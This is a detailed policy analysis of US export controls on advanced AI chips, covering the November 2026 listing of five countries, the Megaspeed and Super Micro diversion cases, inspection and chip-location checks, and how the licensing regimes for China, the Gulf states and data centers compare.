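The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports the new requirements and China's reaction but quotes no Thai official. China's Commerce Ministry warned that the measures could disrupt semiconductor supply chains and indicated that Beijing could retaliate. If Thailand tightens its controls to satisfy Washington, it may offend China, an important trading partner.

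Brazil belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, two of the four multilateral export control regimes, and none of the other four listed countries belongs to either. Weak laws therefore do not explain Brazil's place on the list. Neither regime deals with AI chips, so Brazil could still have a problem with chip smuggling. But BIS published no Brazilian cases, which leaves the government with no specific failing to correct or dispute.

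### Sovereignty

Singapore and Malaysia did not challenge Washington's right to control American chips. Wong set a limit on what Singapore would do for the United States, and Malaysia's trade ministry emphasized that Malaysia would act under its own law. Domestic critics of the trade agreement charged that Malaysia had given up its independence.

According to Wihardja, Southeast Asian governments have tried to stay neutral between the United States and China and to accept data center investment from both, which makes them look like "friends to their own friends' enemies". The day after BIS announced the rule, Wong said that Southeast Asian governments had accepted China's proposal to make 2027 a year of cooperation on AI.

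Helberg answered that US export controls are about national security and meant to keep sensitive technology from "untrustworthy entities". BIS also threatened measures, including import restrictions, against countries that "tolerate evasion". The US government could argue that the November rule binds companies and leaves Singapore free to keep its own laws, but Singapore could face those measures if BIS counted a refusal to enforce US law as tolerance. Wong's promises of firm action and help with inspections may be partly intended to keep BIS from seeing Singapore as tolerating evasion.

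### Unequal treatment beside American companies

American companies can receive chips in the five countries without a license if the supplier reports the shipment, while local companies have to apply. Analysts raised this difference more directly than ministers did. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, told CNA that companies renting from an American cloud provider would be less affected than those wanting their own chips. He expected the rule to hurt countries that hope to host the region's computing power. He slightly overstated this, because the rule hurts local ownership more than hosting. American companies can still put as many chips in Johor as they can obtain.

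Teo asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and did not attack the exemption. Singapore has reason to be careful, because an exemption that hurts a Singapore cloud company also helps some of the foreign investors the government wants to attract. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, she noted that about 6,000 American companies operate in the country and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently announced new activities there.

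According to Helberg, "trustworthy entities" will keep getting American technology, but the rule exempts companies for being American rather than for being secure. The arrangements Singapore is discussing with BIS could bring the rule closer to Helberg's description if they let trustworthy local companies qualify in advance.

### Delays and data center investment

Investment is a larger concern for Malaysia, which has built the most data center capacity of the listed Southeast Asian countries. Data centers made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35 percent, of the investment Malaysia approved between January and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Thailand also has a lot at stake, having attracted $9 billion of data center investment in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with Malaysia's $4 billion, according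 to UN figures cited by CNA.

NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, citing The Edge Malaysia, reports that shares in two Malaysian data center builders fell nearly 20 percent the day after the announcement. One analyst said an earlier US chip rule had delayed project awards by six to seven months. Josh Gilbert of the trading platform eToro expected some investors to wait and see how strictly BIS applied the rule rather than spend hundreds of millions on a data center that might not get its chips.

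The 62 approved Malaysian projects that had not begun operating by November are probably the most exposed, since many still have to buy equipment. Not all need advanced chips, and American-owned projects can get the chips without a license. Royce Tan thought the risk was concentrated in AI facilities with Chinese customers and expected delays but no fundamental change in demand.

It is too early to measure the damage. The approvals through September came before the rule, and the fall in share prices reflects investors' fears on a single day. Hendrichs mentioned Malaysian data center deals that had stalled before BIS announced anything, so the rule cannot be the only cause of the delays.

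Johari said he did not know how the rule would affect companies' financing, but he said it would give investors clear direction. That claim was somewhat inconsistent with his request that Washington clarify the rule, particularly on licensing and on data center services to third parties.

Washington has said nothing that a bank could rely on. Lenders cannot tell from Helberg's assurance about trustworthy entities when a borrower's chips will arrive. A firm deadline for applications from the five countries would help more, as would an approval that a company could get before it started building.

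### Reputation, and a way off the list

The Singapore government talks more about reputation than lost sales. Wong said he wanted to uphold Singapore's name as a "trusted business hub", and Hendrichs agreed that Singapore's standing mattered more than the volume of trade. Singapore was listed even though it had cooperated with the United States. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *MDDI Statement on Singapore's Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), Singapore joined the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding statement on economic security that the United States promoted, in December 2025. Eleven months later, BIS told exporters that the country carried a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

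Two weeks later, Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation and said the United States wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a cooperative government can still have smugglers on its territory. But companies in Singapore still need licenses, and the praise came from the State Department, which does not run the list.

The listed governments also don't know what would get them removed. BIS gave no criteria in its summary of the rule. Singapore had faced the same problem under the Diffusion Rule. When a member of parliament asked in February 2025 what the country would have to do to join the group of favored allies, Tan replied that the United States had not communicated any specific requirements. Some analysts see the listing as a chance to raise standards. Wihardja called it a "good wake-up call" that could make the region more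 attractive to investors in the medium and long run.

That argument would be stronger if better standards led to a definite result. Helberg's statement that trustworthy entities would keep their access gives companies some guidance on how to behave, but it doesn't explain how a country can leave the list. BIS could publish a few conditions for removal, such as a working permit system, prompt answers to US requests and a certain number of successful inspections. Indonesia would then know whether a new export control law was worth the effort. BIS may prefer to keep its discretion, because a country that met every published condition would have a strong claim to removal even if US intelligence agencies still had concerns about it.

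## Megaspeed and Super Micro: whether reports and inspections detect diversion

Singapore's offer to help US officials check companies is useful only if the checks find missing chips, and two cases give some idea of whether they do. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and two governments are still trying to find out where it all went. In the other case, US prosecutors accuse three people associated with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, of sending servers to China using false paperwork and decoys.

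### Megaspeed from 2023 to 2026

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which relays a New York Times investigation. In 2024 Megaspeed committed to buy about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the following year. Bloomberg later found that its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025 and called the company the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

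Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Megaspeed's ownership matters because, without a Chinese parent, it could import most of its hardware into Malaysia without a license, so BIS had no application to review.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up signs of diversion, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department summarized in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Singapore's police and customs service began a separate investigation in February 2025, without a request from any other country. In May, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

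On June 24, 2025, BIS officials conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, with Singapore police present. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says this was how it learned of US interest in the company, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. So for at least four months, the two governments had been investigating the same company without sharing information.

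Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, but this may not have cut off the supply. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips afterward and has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered its subsidiaries, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). The Commerce Department has not confirmed his claim, but it is possible because Nvidia's list does not legally bind the server makers and resellers that also sell its chips.

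Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers (NDTV Profit, *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*). In November 2026 it added that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*).

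BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. By early December, neither country had announced charges against Megaspeed.

### What the June 2025 check could show

BIS has not published its findings, so an outsider cannot tell whether its inspection cleared Megaspeed. The company cites the inspection as evidence of its innocence. The joint statement says only that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which suggests that the inspection did not clear the company.

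On a visit like this, officials can compare serial numbers with the supplier's records, see whether the servers are running, and ask for contracts and shipping papers. Matching numbers are fairly good evidence that those machines were in that building on June 24, but they don't show where the machines were a month later. Tom's Hardware mentions schemes in which smugglers removed chips from servers after an inspection.

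Megaspeed's hardware was also spread over several countries. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the companies under investigation exported their servers through Singapore to Malaysia. The police are investigating whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared. An inspector in Singapore could see the paperwork for all the servers but could inspect only the machines still in Singapore.

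The ministry said that the police could not rely solely on the companies' declarations and had to compare them with records from the places the servers came from and went to. It could not get some records from the United States, including those of the supplier Super Micro, which it says gave "limited cooperation".

In February 2026, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over the suspected false declarations, but they gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company. They lacked some of the records they needed to check the declarations, so their decision is weak evidence of whether the declarations were true. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. After the blacklisting, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigation concerns only breaches of Singapore law, according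 to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

The most useful clue in the case seems to have come from comparing Megaspeed's imports with the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that the two did not match. If a server with eight H100s costs $300,000, $4.6 billion buys about 15,300 servers, which hold roughly 123,000 chips and draw up to 156 megawatts before cooling. If a company bought this much and disclosed only 50 megawatts of data centers, officials would have reason to ask where the other servers were. There could be an innocent answer, such as servers still in storage or in space rented from someone else.

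Even a perfect count of the chips would not show who uses them. The New York Times reported allegations that Megaspeed had re-exported chips to China and that it had made them available to Chinese companies. Until November 2026, BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR. Megaspeed could therefore have kept all its chips in Malaysia, passed every inspection, and still supplied Chinese developers with computing power.

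### Seventeen months from inspection to blacklisting

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List almost 17 months after the visit. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Senator Pete Ricketts said the department still had to explain why it took so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that the decision was Commerce's.

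Commerce had been suspicious since 2024, so poor detection does not explain the delay. The department had not added any company to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that it was holding off on listing more than 100 Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. That policy may not have been the reason for Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore. Still, the episode shows that an inspection can raise suspicions without anyone acting on them. BIS did not need the strong evidence required for a criminal case, because it based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies could divert chips.

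The six other companies are Megaspeed's parent, three subsidiaries in Malaysia, one in Thailand, and a Singapore company that is owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of the subsidiaries. BIS will probably refuse licenses to supply any of them.

CNA reports that Megaspeed also has subsidiaries in Indonesia and Australia, which The Straits Times does not name among the listed companies. Because BIS has suspended its Affiliates Rule, a listing does not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. Chips for Indonesia have needed a license since November 19 regardless of any listing, but chips for Australia generally do not need one, so a supplier there would have to notice the subsidiary's connection to Megaspeed on its own.

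McGuire also said the listing lacks the usual footnote extending it to foreign-made goods that contain US technology, which could leave another gap. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejects this reading and says exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they were made. BIS is probably right about most leading chips, since its other rules already cover them, but the omission could matter for ordinary parts.

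### The Super Micro prosecution

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. They are charged with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

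According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the servers then went to customers in China without a license, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion covers everything the company bought, though news stories often give it as the value of the smuggled servers. At $300,000 a server, $510 million would be about 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips, in about three weeks. Newer chips cost more, so the true number may be lower.

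The indictment describes attempts to defeat three separate checks:

| Check | Who made it | What prosecutors allege | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user paperwork | Super Micro | The documents falsely named the Southeast Asian company as the end user | The sales went ahead |
| Warehouse audit, August 2025 | Super Micro | Non-working replicas stood in for servers already in China | Not in the announcement |
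| Later warehouse inspection | Commerce Department | Some of the same replicas were there | Not in the announcement |

If the allegations are true, the paperwork failed. It depended on the buyer's honesty, and a senior executive of the seller is among those accused of arranging the lie. Super Micro had a compliance team, but one of the defendants sat on the board that oversaw the company's managers. Any system that has suppliers collect their customers' statements, as the November 2026 rule on remote access does, has this weakness, because the supplier earns money from the sale and its own employees may want the statement to be false.

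The physical checks are harder to judge. The Justice Department calls the replicas "an attempt to pass" the Commerce inspection, which leaves open whether they fooled the inspectors, who may already have been suspicious. Surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the replicas, and investigators also describe the defendants' encrypted messages. This is much better evidence than a warehouse visit could have produced, but the government has not said what first drew its attention to the company.

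The allegations weaken the argument by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that officials can easily check for smuggling by counting server racks. Prosecutors describe thousands of replica servers made to fool anyone counting them. To detect replicas, inspectors have to switch the machines on and check the chips' identities electronically.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, identified the buyer as a Bangkok company and said that Alibaba was among the end customers. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Super Micro, the Bangkok company or the brokers, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. If Bloomberg is right about the buyer, BIS would not ordinarily have seen these orders before they shipped, because exports of these servers to Thailand did not need a license in 2024 and 2025, though they do now. Had a license been required, a false end-user statement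 might have fooled BIS as well, but officials could have asked why an obscure company needed $2.5 billion of servers.

Sun has since pleaded guilty, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial, originally due in November 2026, has reportedly moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed roughly as prosecutors describe it, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did.

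### How many chips get through

Nobody has a good count of diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one server in the example above. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

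These are only the cases C4ADS could trace, so their total is a minimum. The true total is evidently far higher, since three weeks in the Super Micro indictment alone involved 38 times as much money.

Estimates of the total are much larger and much less certain. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked from reported cases and had to assume how many go unreported. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would total about 2.2 billion TPP, almost three times what the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-group country import over three years.

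The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* gives a similar figure, "perhaps hundreds of thousands", which it attributes to experts without explaining their method. The figure may not be independent of the think tank's estimate.

The government's joint statement on Megaspeed counts 17 defendants in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, which could mean that enforcement has improved or that there is more smuggling to find. The Super Micro case makes the middle of the range look more plausible than the bottom, because one alleged network would have moved more than 10,000 chips in three weeks if the servers cost what the example assumes.

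### Too few inspectors

BIS has few people to carry out inspections. In the mid-2020s it had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, and the one in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia. With help from other officials, BIS completed somewhat more than 1,000 end-use checks a year, on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. Congress gave BIS more money for 2026, so these numbers may have risen, but the workload has grown too. Malaysia alone had 55 data centers running in November 2026, and BIS now has to review license applications from five more countries.

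Even a few inspectors can detect missing chips, because they can check a random sample. Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers and 300 are missing. If inspectors pick 100 serial numbers at random and ask to see those machines, the chance that they pick none of the missing ones is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5 percent. One visit of a day or two would therefore probably reveal that servers are missing.

Inspections can detect diversion only if the inspectors choose which servers to check, have a complete list of what the operator bought, and can tell a real server from a replica. The operator also must not be able to borrow servers from another site for the inspection. More officers would help BIS guard against borrowing by letting it visit several sites at once and return without warning. In Singapore or Malaysia, though, unannounced visits need the host government's agreement.

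### How location checks work

Technical location checks, which Congress was close to requiring in December 2026, could cover the time between visits. With signal timing, the method that gets the most attention, a check has four steps:

1. A trusted server whose position is known, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
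3. The landmark confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the exchange took.
4. It works out the greatest possible distance, which is the speed of light multiplied by half the time.

Each millisecond of round-trip time adds at most 150 kilometers to the chip's possible distance. Signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route, so the chip is usually much closer than the calculated limit.

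How useful the result is depends on where the landmark is. If a landmark in Bangkok gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, which doesn't rule out the Chinese city of Kunming, less than 1,300 kilometers away. A reply in 8 milliseconds would rule out Kunming, because it puts the chip within 1,200 kilometers. A data center near China's border needs a landmark close by, or several in different directions.

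Such a check would have seriously hindered the scheme in the Super Micro indictment. A non-working replica has no key and cannot respond, while the real server in China could respond, but too slowly to appear to be in Southeast Asia. Within weeks of delivery, and without a warehouse inspection, Super Micro or BIS would have seen thousands of machines responding late or not at all.

A chip's failure to reply is weaker evidence than a fast reply, because the server may be in storage, under repair or on a network with no outside connection. But inspectors can use missing replies to decide which buildings to visit first, which may be the biggest benefit when a dozen officers cover the whole world. The evidence also comes from the chip, so it does not depend on the buyer's statement or the seller's willingness to doubt it. It does depend on the chip's key staying secret, because another machine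 could answer in the chip's place if someone copied the key.

For Megaspeed, location checks could show whether its chips are in Malaysia, but not who is using them.

### What companies have tried, and what they object to

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to end up in China. Trackers can follow a shipment to its destination, but this method covers only a few shipments, and smugglers who know about it will look for the devices.

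In December 2025, Nvidia presented software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including their location. Because customers could choose whether to install it, the software was useful to honest companies that wanted evidence for BIS but did little against smugglers. The Fleet Intelligence requirement that Nvidia announced for neoclouds in November 2026 goes further, though by early December it was too recent to judge how well it works. It might not cover a reseller or front company that claims to be an ordinary business.

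Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia has argued smuggling is less attractive than it looks, because diverted servers get no official support or software updates. This probably reduces the value of a smuggled server, but evidently not enough to deter buyers in China, if they were taking $510 million worth in three weeks.

The company also objected on security grounds, arguing in August 2025 that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would give hackers a way in. That is a good argument against a kill switch, which could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers if the wrong person got control of it. It is a weaker argument against signal timing, which only requires the chip to reply to a message. Still, the software that sends the reply could have flaws, and the landmark's operator would hold a valuable map of the world's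 AI data centers.

Buyers are more likely to worry about that map. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A ministry in Jakarta or a bank in Frankfurt could have the same concern without wanting to break any rule. Some of these buyers keep their most sensitive systems off outside networks, so the chips could not respond to a remote landmark. Those sites would need either a guarded landmark inside the building or regular visits from an auditor.

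The June 2026 House amendment would accept such audits in place of signal timing. After the Super Micro allegations, the Commerce Department has good reason to require auditors to query the chips for their identities instead of only counting the servers.

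## How the cases differ from conventional licensing and from one another

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that false paperwork hid who would use the servers. The most detailed written statements that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires about AI chips are set out in its rule on sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. China is not a partner state, and the rule requires no promise from its government. The rule is still useful for comparison with the other cases because its conditions are public, while most of the terms agreed with the UAE and Saudi Arabia are secret.

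### What an exporter certifies for China

The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory, qualifies. The B200, at 36,000 TPP, does not. BIS used to presume denial for all these chips. It now reviews applications for the weaker ones case by case if the exporter certifies that:

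- US customers have enough of the product, and the exports will not delay their orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips or take factory capacity away from them
- the computing power of the chips exported to China and Macau is at most 50 percent of what the same model has provided to customers in the United States
- the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and no blacklisted party will have remote access to them
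- a recipient that rents out computing power will not pass on models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, or without BIS's authorization
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before it leaves

The exporter must also describe the recipient's customer checks and physical security. It must list the intended remote users who are, or whose ultimate parent is, located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia or five other countries.

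If US customers had received 400,000 H200s since the chip's launch, exporters could send up to 200,000 to China. The allowance grows with US sales of the same model, so it stops growing once US customers move on to newer chips. The regulation does not specify whose sales count. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) interprets it as counting only the exporter's own. Otherwise, a server maker would need Nvidia's sales figures before it could sign the certification.

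The promise about factory capacity may be the hardest to make honestly. Nvidia's newer chips come from the same manufacturer as the H200 and use similar production technology. If American customers are waiting for those newer chips, Nvidia has to show that the capacity used for China's H200s would not otherwise have been used to fill their orders. A month before the rule, Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US buyers priority. BIS introduced a similar priority by regulation, but only for sales covered by the rule.

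The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. It chooses and tests a sample from each batch. The test can reveal that a chip is more powerful than the application stated, but it cannot reveal a hidden customer.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first, which lets the government charge a tariff on them. Morgan Lewis reports that on January 14 the White House announced a 25 percent tariff on imported chips with the same performance limits, with exemptions for chips that stay in the United States for various uses. The president had earlier said he would allow H200 sales to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the import instead.

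BIS expected the rule to add 100 license applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate cannot include the time needed to collect sales figures, customer lists and laboratory results. An exporter that does all this work avoids only the presumption of denial, and BIS can still refuse the license.

### Liability for a false certification

A false certification carries the same penalties as any other false statement in export licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Enforcement and Protective Measures* forbids false or misleading certifications, whether made to US officials directly or through another person. A data center in Shanghai that gives Nvidia a false list of remote users therefore breaks the rule, although BIS might have trouble collecting a fine from it.

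Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For $30 million worth of H200s, that would be $60 million. BIS can also bar a violator from dealing in goods subject to the EAR, which could hurt a data center more than a fine. Willful violations are crimes punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

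BIS generally does not have to prove intent to impose a civil penalty. A federal appeals court accepted this in 1993, under the law that preceded the current act. An exporter that in good faith passes on a customer's lie therefore faces some risk, though BIS would probably treat it more leniently than one that ignored warning signs. Morgan Lewis warns that recent enforcement cases show a buyer's certification is not enough when other evidence suggests it is false.

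A certification also remains in effect after the signer submits it. If the exporter learns in 2027 that the Shanghai data center plans to rent chips to a military institute, it must immediately notify BIS in writing. The duty begins when a reasonably careful person would realize that an important fact has changed or may change, so the exporter does not have to find proof first.

### The cases side by side

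| Case | Who makes the promise | To whom | What is reported, and how often | Who verifies | What happens on breach | Are the terms public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional license | Exporter, sometimes the buyer | BIS | Facts about the sale, in the application; later reports if the license requires them | BIS and US officials abroad | Fines, prison, loss of export rights | The rules are; individual licenses are not |
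| China, January 2026 | Exporter, partly relying on the recipient | BIS | US sales, customer checks and remote users, in the application; test results before export | US laboratory for performance, BIS for the rest | Same as for a conventional license | Yes |
| AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Governments seeking a higher cap; validated end users | US government; BIS | Validated end users' chips, at least twice a year | BIS and outside security assessors | Loss of the agreement or validated status; penalties for companies | Company conditions, yes; government assurances, no |
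| UAE | UAE government; Emirati companies, at least in 2025 | US government | No reports required in the July 2026 rule; earlier requirements are secret | BIS's officer there, with Emirati authorities | Not published; BIS can remove companies from its list | The list is; the agreement is not |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi government; Humain | US government | Humain must report, but the details are secret | Not published | Not published | No |
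| March 2026 draft, withdrawn | Buyer's government, for large orders | US government | Disclosure of the buyer's business, according to one account | Exporter for small orders; perhaps US officials for large ones | Not reported | Only through leaks |
| Five countries, November 2026 | License applicant; the governments promise nothing | BIS | Exempt shipments to American companies, monthly | BIS | Company penalties; possible trade measures against the country | Yes, except how countries get on or off the list |
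| Data centers' customers, November 2026 | Data center operator | Supplier, which must be able to inform BIS | Customer checks; no fixed schedule | Supplier, then BIS | Company penalties; refusal to answer can block supply | Yes |

### Duties after delivery

BIS makes its main decision on a conventional license before the goods ship. The exporter must still correct its statements afterward, and the buyer needs permission for certain resales. But unless the license has special conditions, the Qatari operator with 1,000 H100s would not have to send BIS an inventory every six months or find out who had acquired its customers.

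The Diffusion Rule would have required such inventories from validated end users. The rule on data centers' customers does not require one, but it may demand more of operators in practice, because a new customer or a takeover can create a license requirement years after delivery.

The license requirement for the five countries is much closer to ordinary licensing. Once BIS approves the Malaysian telecom company's purchase, the rule does not require the company to file periodic reports.

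Less trusted buyers do not always face stricter duties. For China, the exporter must list remote users when it applies, but the January rule requires no regular updates. Morgan Lewis suggests that exporters ask the recipient for periodic certifications anyway. A German operator, by contrast, must monitor its customers for as long as it runs the chips. Compared with the January rule, the November rule relies less on what BIS can learn before the shipment and more on what the operator learns afterward.

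### The buyer and its government

In conventional licensing, BIS may ask a government for an assurance covering a single sale, whereas the assurances in the Gulf agreements cover a whole industry. The Malaysian government has given no assurance under the November rule, but BIS still judges its conduct.

A negotiated promise is better for a government in one respect, because the government can object to terms it cannot fulfill and later show that it kept its word. Malaysia, by contrast, has no agreed standard to cite if BIS finds its conduct inadequate.

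The comparison with China is awkward for the five countries because BIS would review a Malaysian company's application for H200s case by case, formally the same standard it applies to a company in Shanghai. But the Malaysian company's supplier does not have to meet the 50 percent limit or send the chips to an American laboratory, and the company can apply for more powerful chips without facing a presumption of denial.

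Customs powers are little help in finding out who logs into a data center. That may be why BIS gets this information from companies even in Germany, where it has few doubts about the authorities.

### Published rules and private terms

Published conditions let a company estimate its chances before it buys land or orders a power connection. They also let outsiders ask whether BIS is treating two applicants alike. The January rule is easy to study in this way, but a company can meet every condition and still be refused.

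Negotiated terms can fit a particular buyer better than public conditions. A five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi may need protections that would make no sense for a hospital's server room. The Diffusion Rule tried to combine the two approaches, with detailed public conditions for companies and negotiated assurances from governments.

Under the January rule, the terms are also public while security details stay private. The published rule requires an exporter to describe the recipient's physical security, but the description itself stays in the license file, which the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps confidential. The United States and the UAE could likewise publish their terms and keep security details private.

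### Security and investment

Guards, customer checks and inspections are needed only because a buyer might divert chips, but the UAE's matching investment would have a purpose even without that risk.

Bureau of Industry and Security officials meant the January rule's 50 percent limit to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, so it is also unrelated to the recipient's honesty. The UAE's matching investment could serve the same aim, as could the Diffusion Rule's requirement that American validated end users keep half of their computing power in the United States.

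The 50 percent limit restricts the number of chips a buyer can get, while an investment condition lets a rich buyer get more by spending more. If the UAE doubled its data centers in both the UAE and the United States, it would keep its promise and have twice as much computing power in Abu Dhabi. That is a sensible bargain if Washington mainly wants to stay ahead of the UAE, but it does little to address concerns about how much computing power a Chinese customer could obtain there, which would also have doubled.

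The tariff on H200s has less to do with security. It raises money for the US government and makes the chips more expensive, but paying it does not make a Chinese buyer less likely to misuse them.

### Ownership and location

The rules can treat one Chinese company in four ways when it wants to use 1,000 H200s:

- In its own building in Shanghai, the January rule allows case-by-case review.
- In its subsidiary's building in Singapore, BIS presumes denial.
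- On chips rented from a German operator in Frankfurt, the November rule allows case-by-case review.
- On chips rented in Texas, no export license is needed.

The subsidiary in Singapore has a worse chance of getting a license than its parent in Shanghai, which is surprising because US officials can visit a Singapore data center more easily and the Singapore government has offered to help them. Morgan Lewis explains the presumption of denial as a way to stop companies from evading the rules through subsidiaries in third countries. This explanation fits the B300, which the parent could hardly get at home. It fits the H200 less well, because the parent may be able to apply directly, which gives the subsidiary less reason to evade the rules. BIS may want these sales to go through American laboratories and customs, where it can count them.

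American ownership exempts a buyer in Malaysia from the license requirement, but not one in Qatar. To work out its duties for each building, a multinational therefore has to consider its own nationality, the country where the building is located, and who uses the chips.

### Validated end users and license conditions

Many of these duties are older than the AI chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created its validated end user program in 2007, initially for China. According to its *Validated End User Program FAQs*, companies that joined had to use the goods they received only for civilian purposes and agree in writing to periodic visits by US officials. Rules from BIS (2014) required annual reports from companies that reexported goods to these users, and allowed US officials to review records on site.

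In October 2024, three months before the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the Validated End User program to data centers (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). Approved data centers had to report their inventory every six months (Export Compliance Daily, 2024), and reexporters that supplied them had to report twice a year instead of once. The vetting covered the company's plans for its technology and its ability to prevent the misuse of computing power, according to BIS's section on the program.

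*Data Center Validated End User Program*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, explains that the evaluation would also consider the host country's assurances and that an interested company's government would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. The combination of customer vetting, regular reports, inspections and government assurances therefore predates the Diffusion Rule.

The November rule changed who had to accept such duties. A company joined the validated end user program to avoid repeated license applications, and if it disliked the conditions, it could apply for ordinary licenses instead. An operator in Frankfurt that wants more advanced chips cannot avoid the November rule by staying out of a program.

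Data centers can also no longer use the voluntary route. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule removed their validated end user authorization along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

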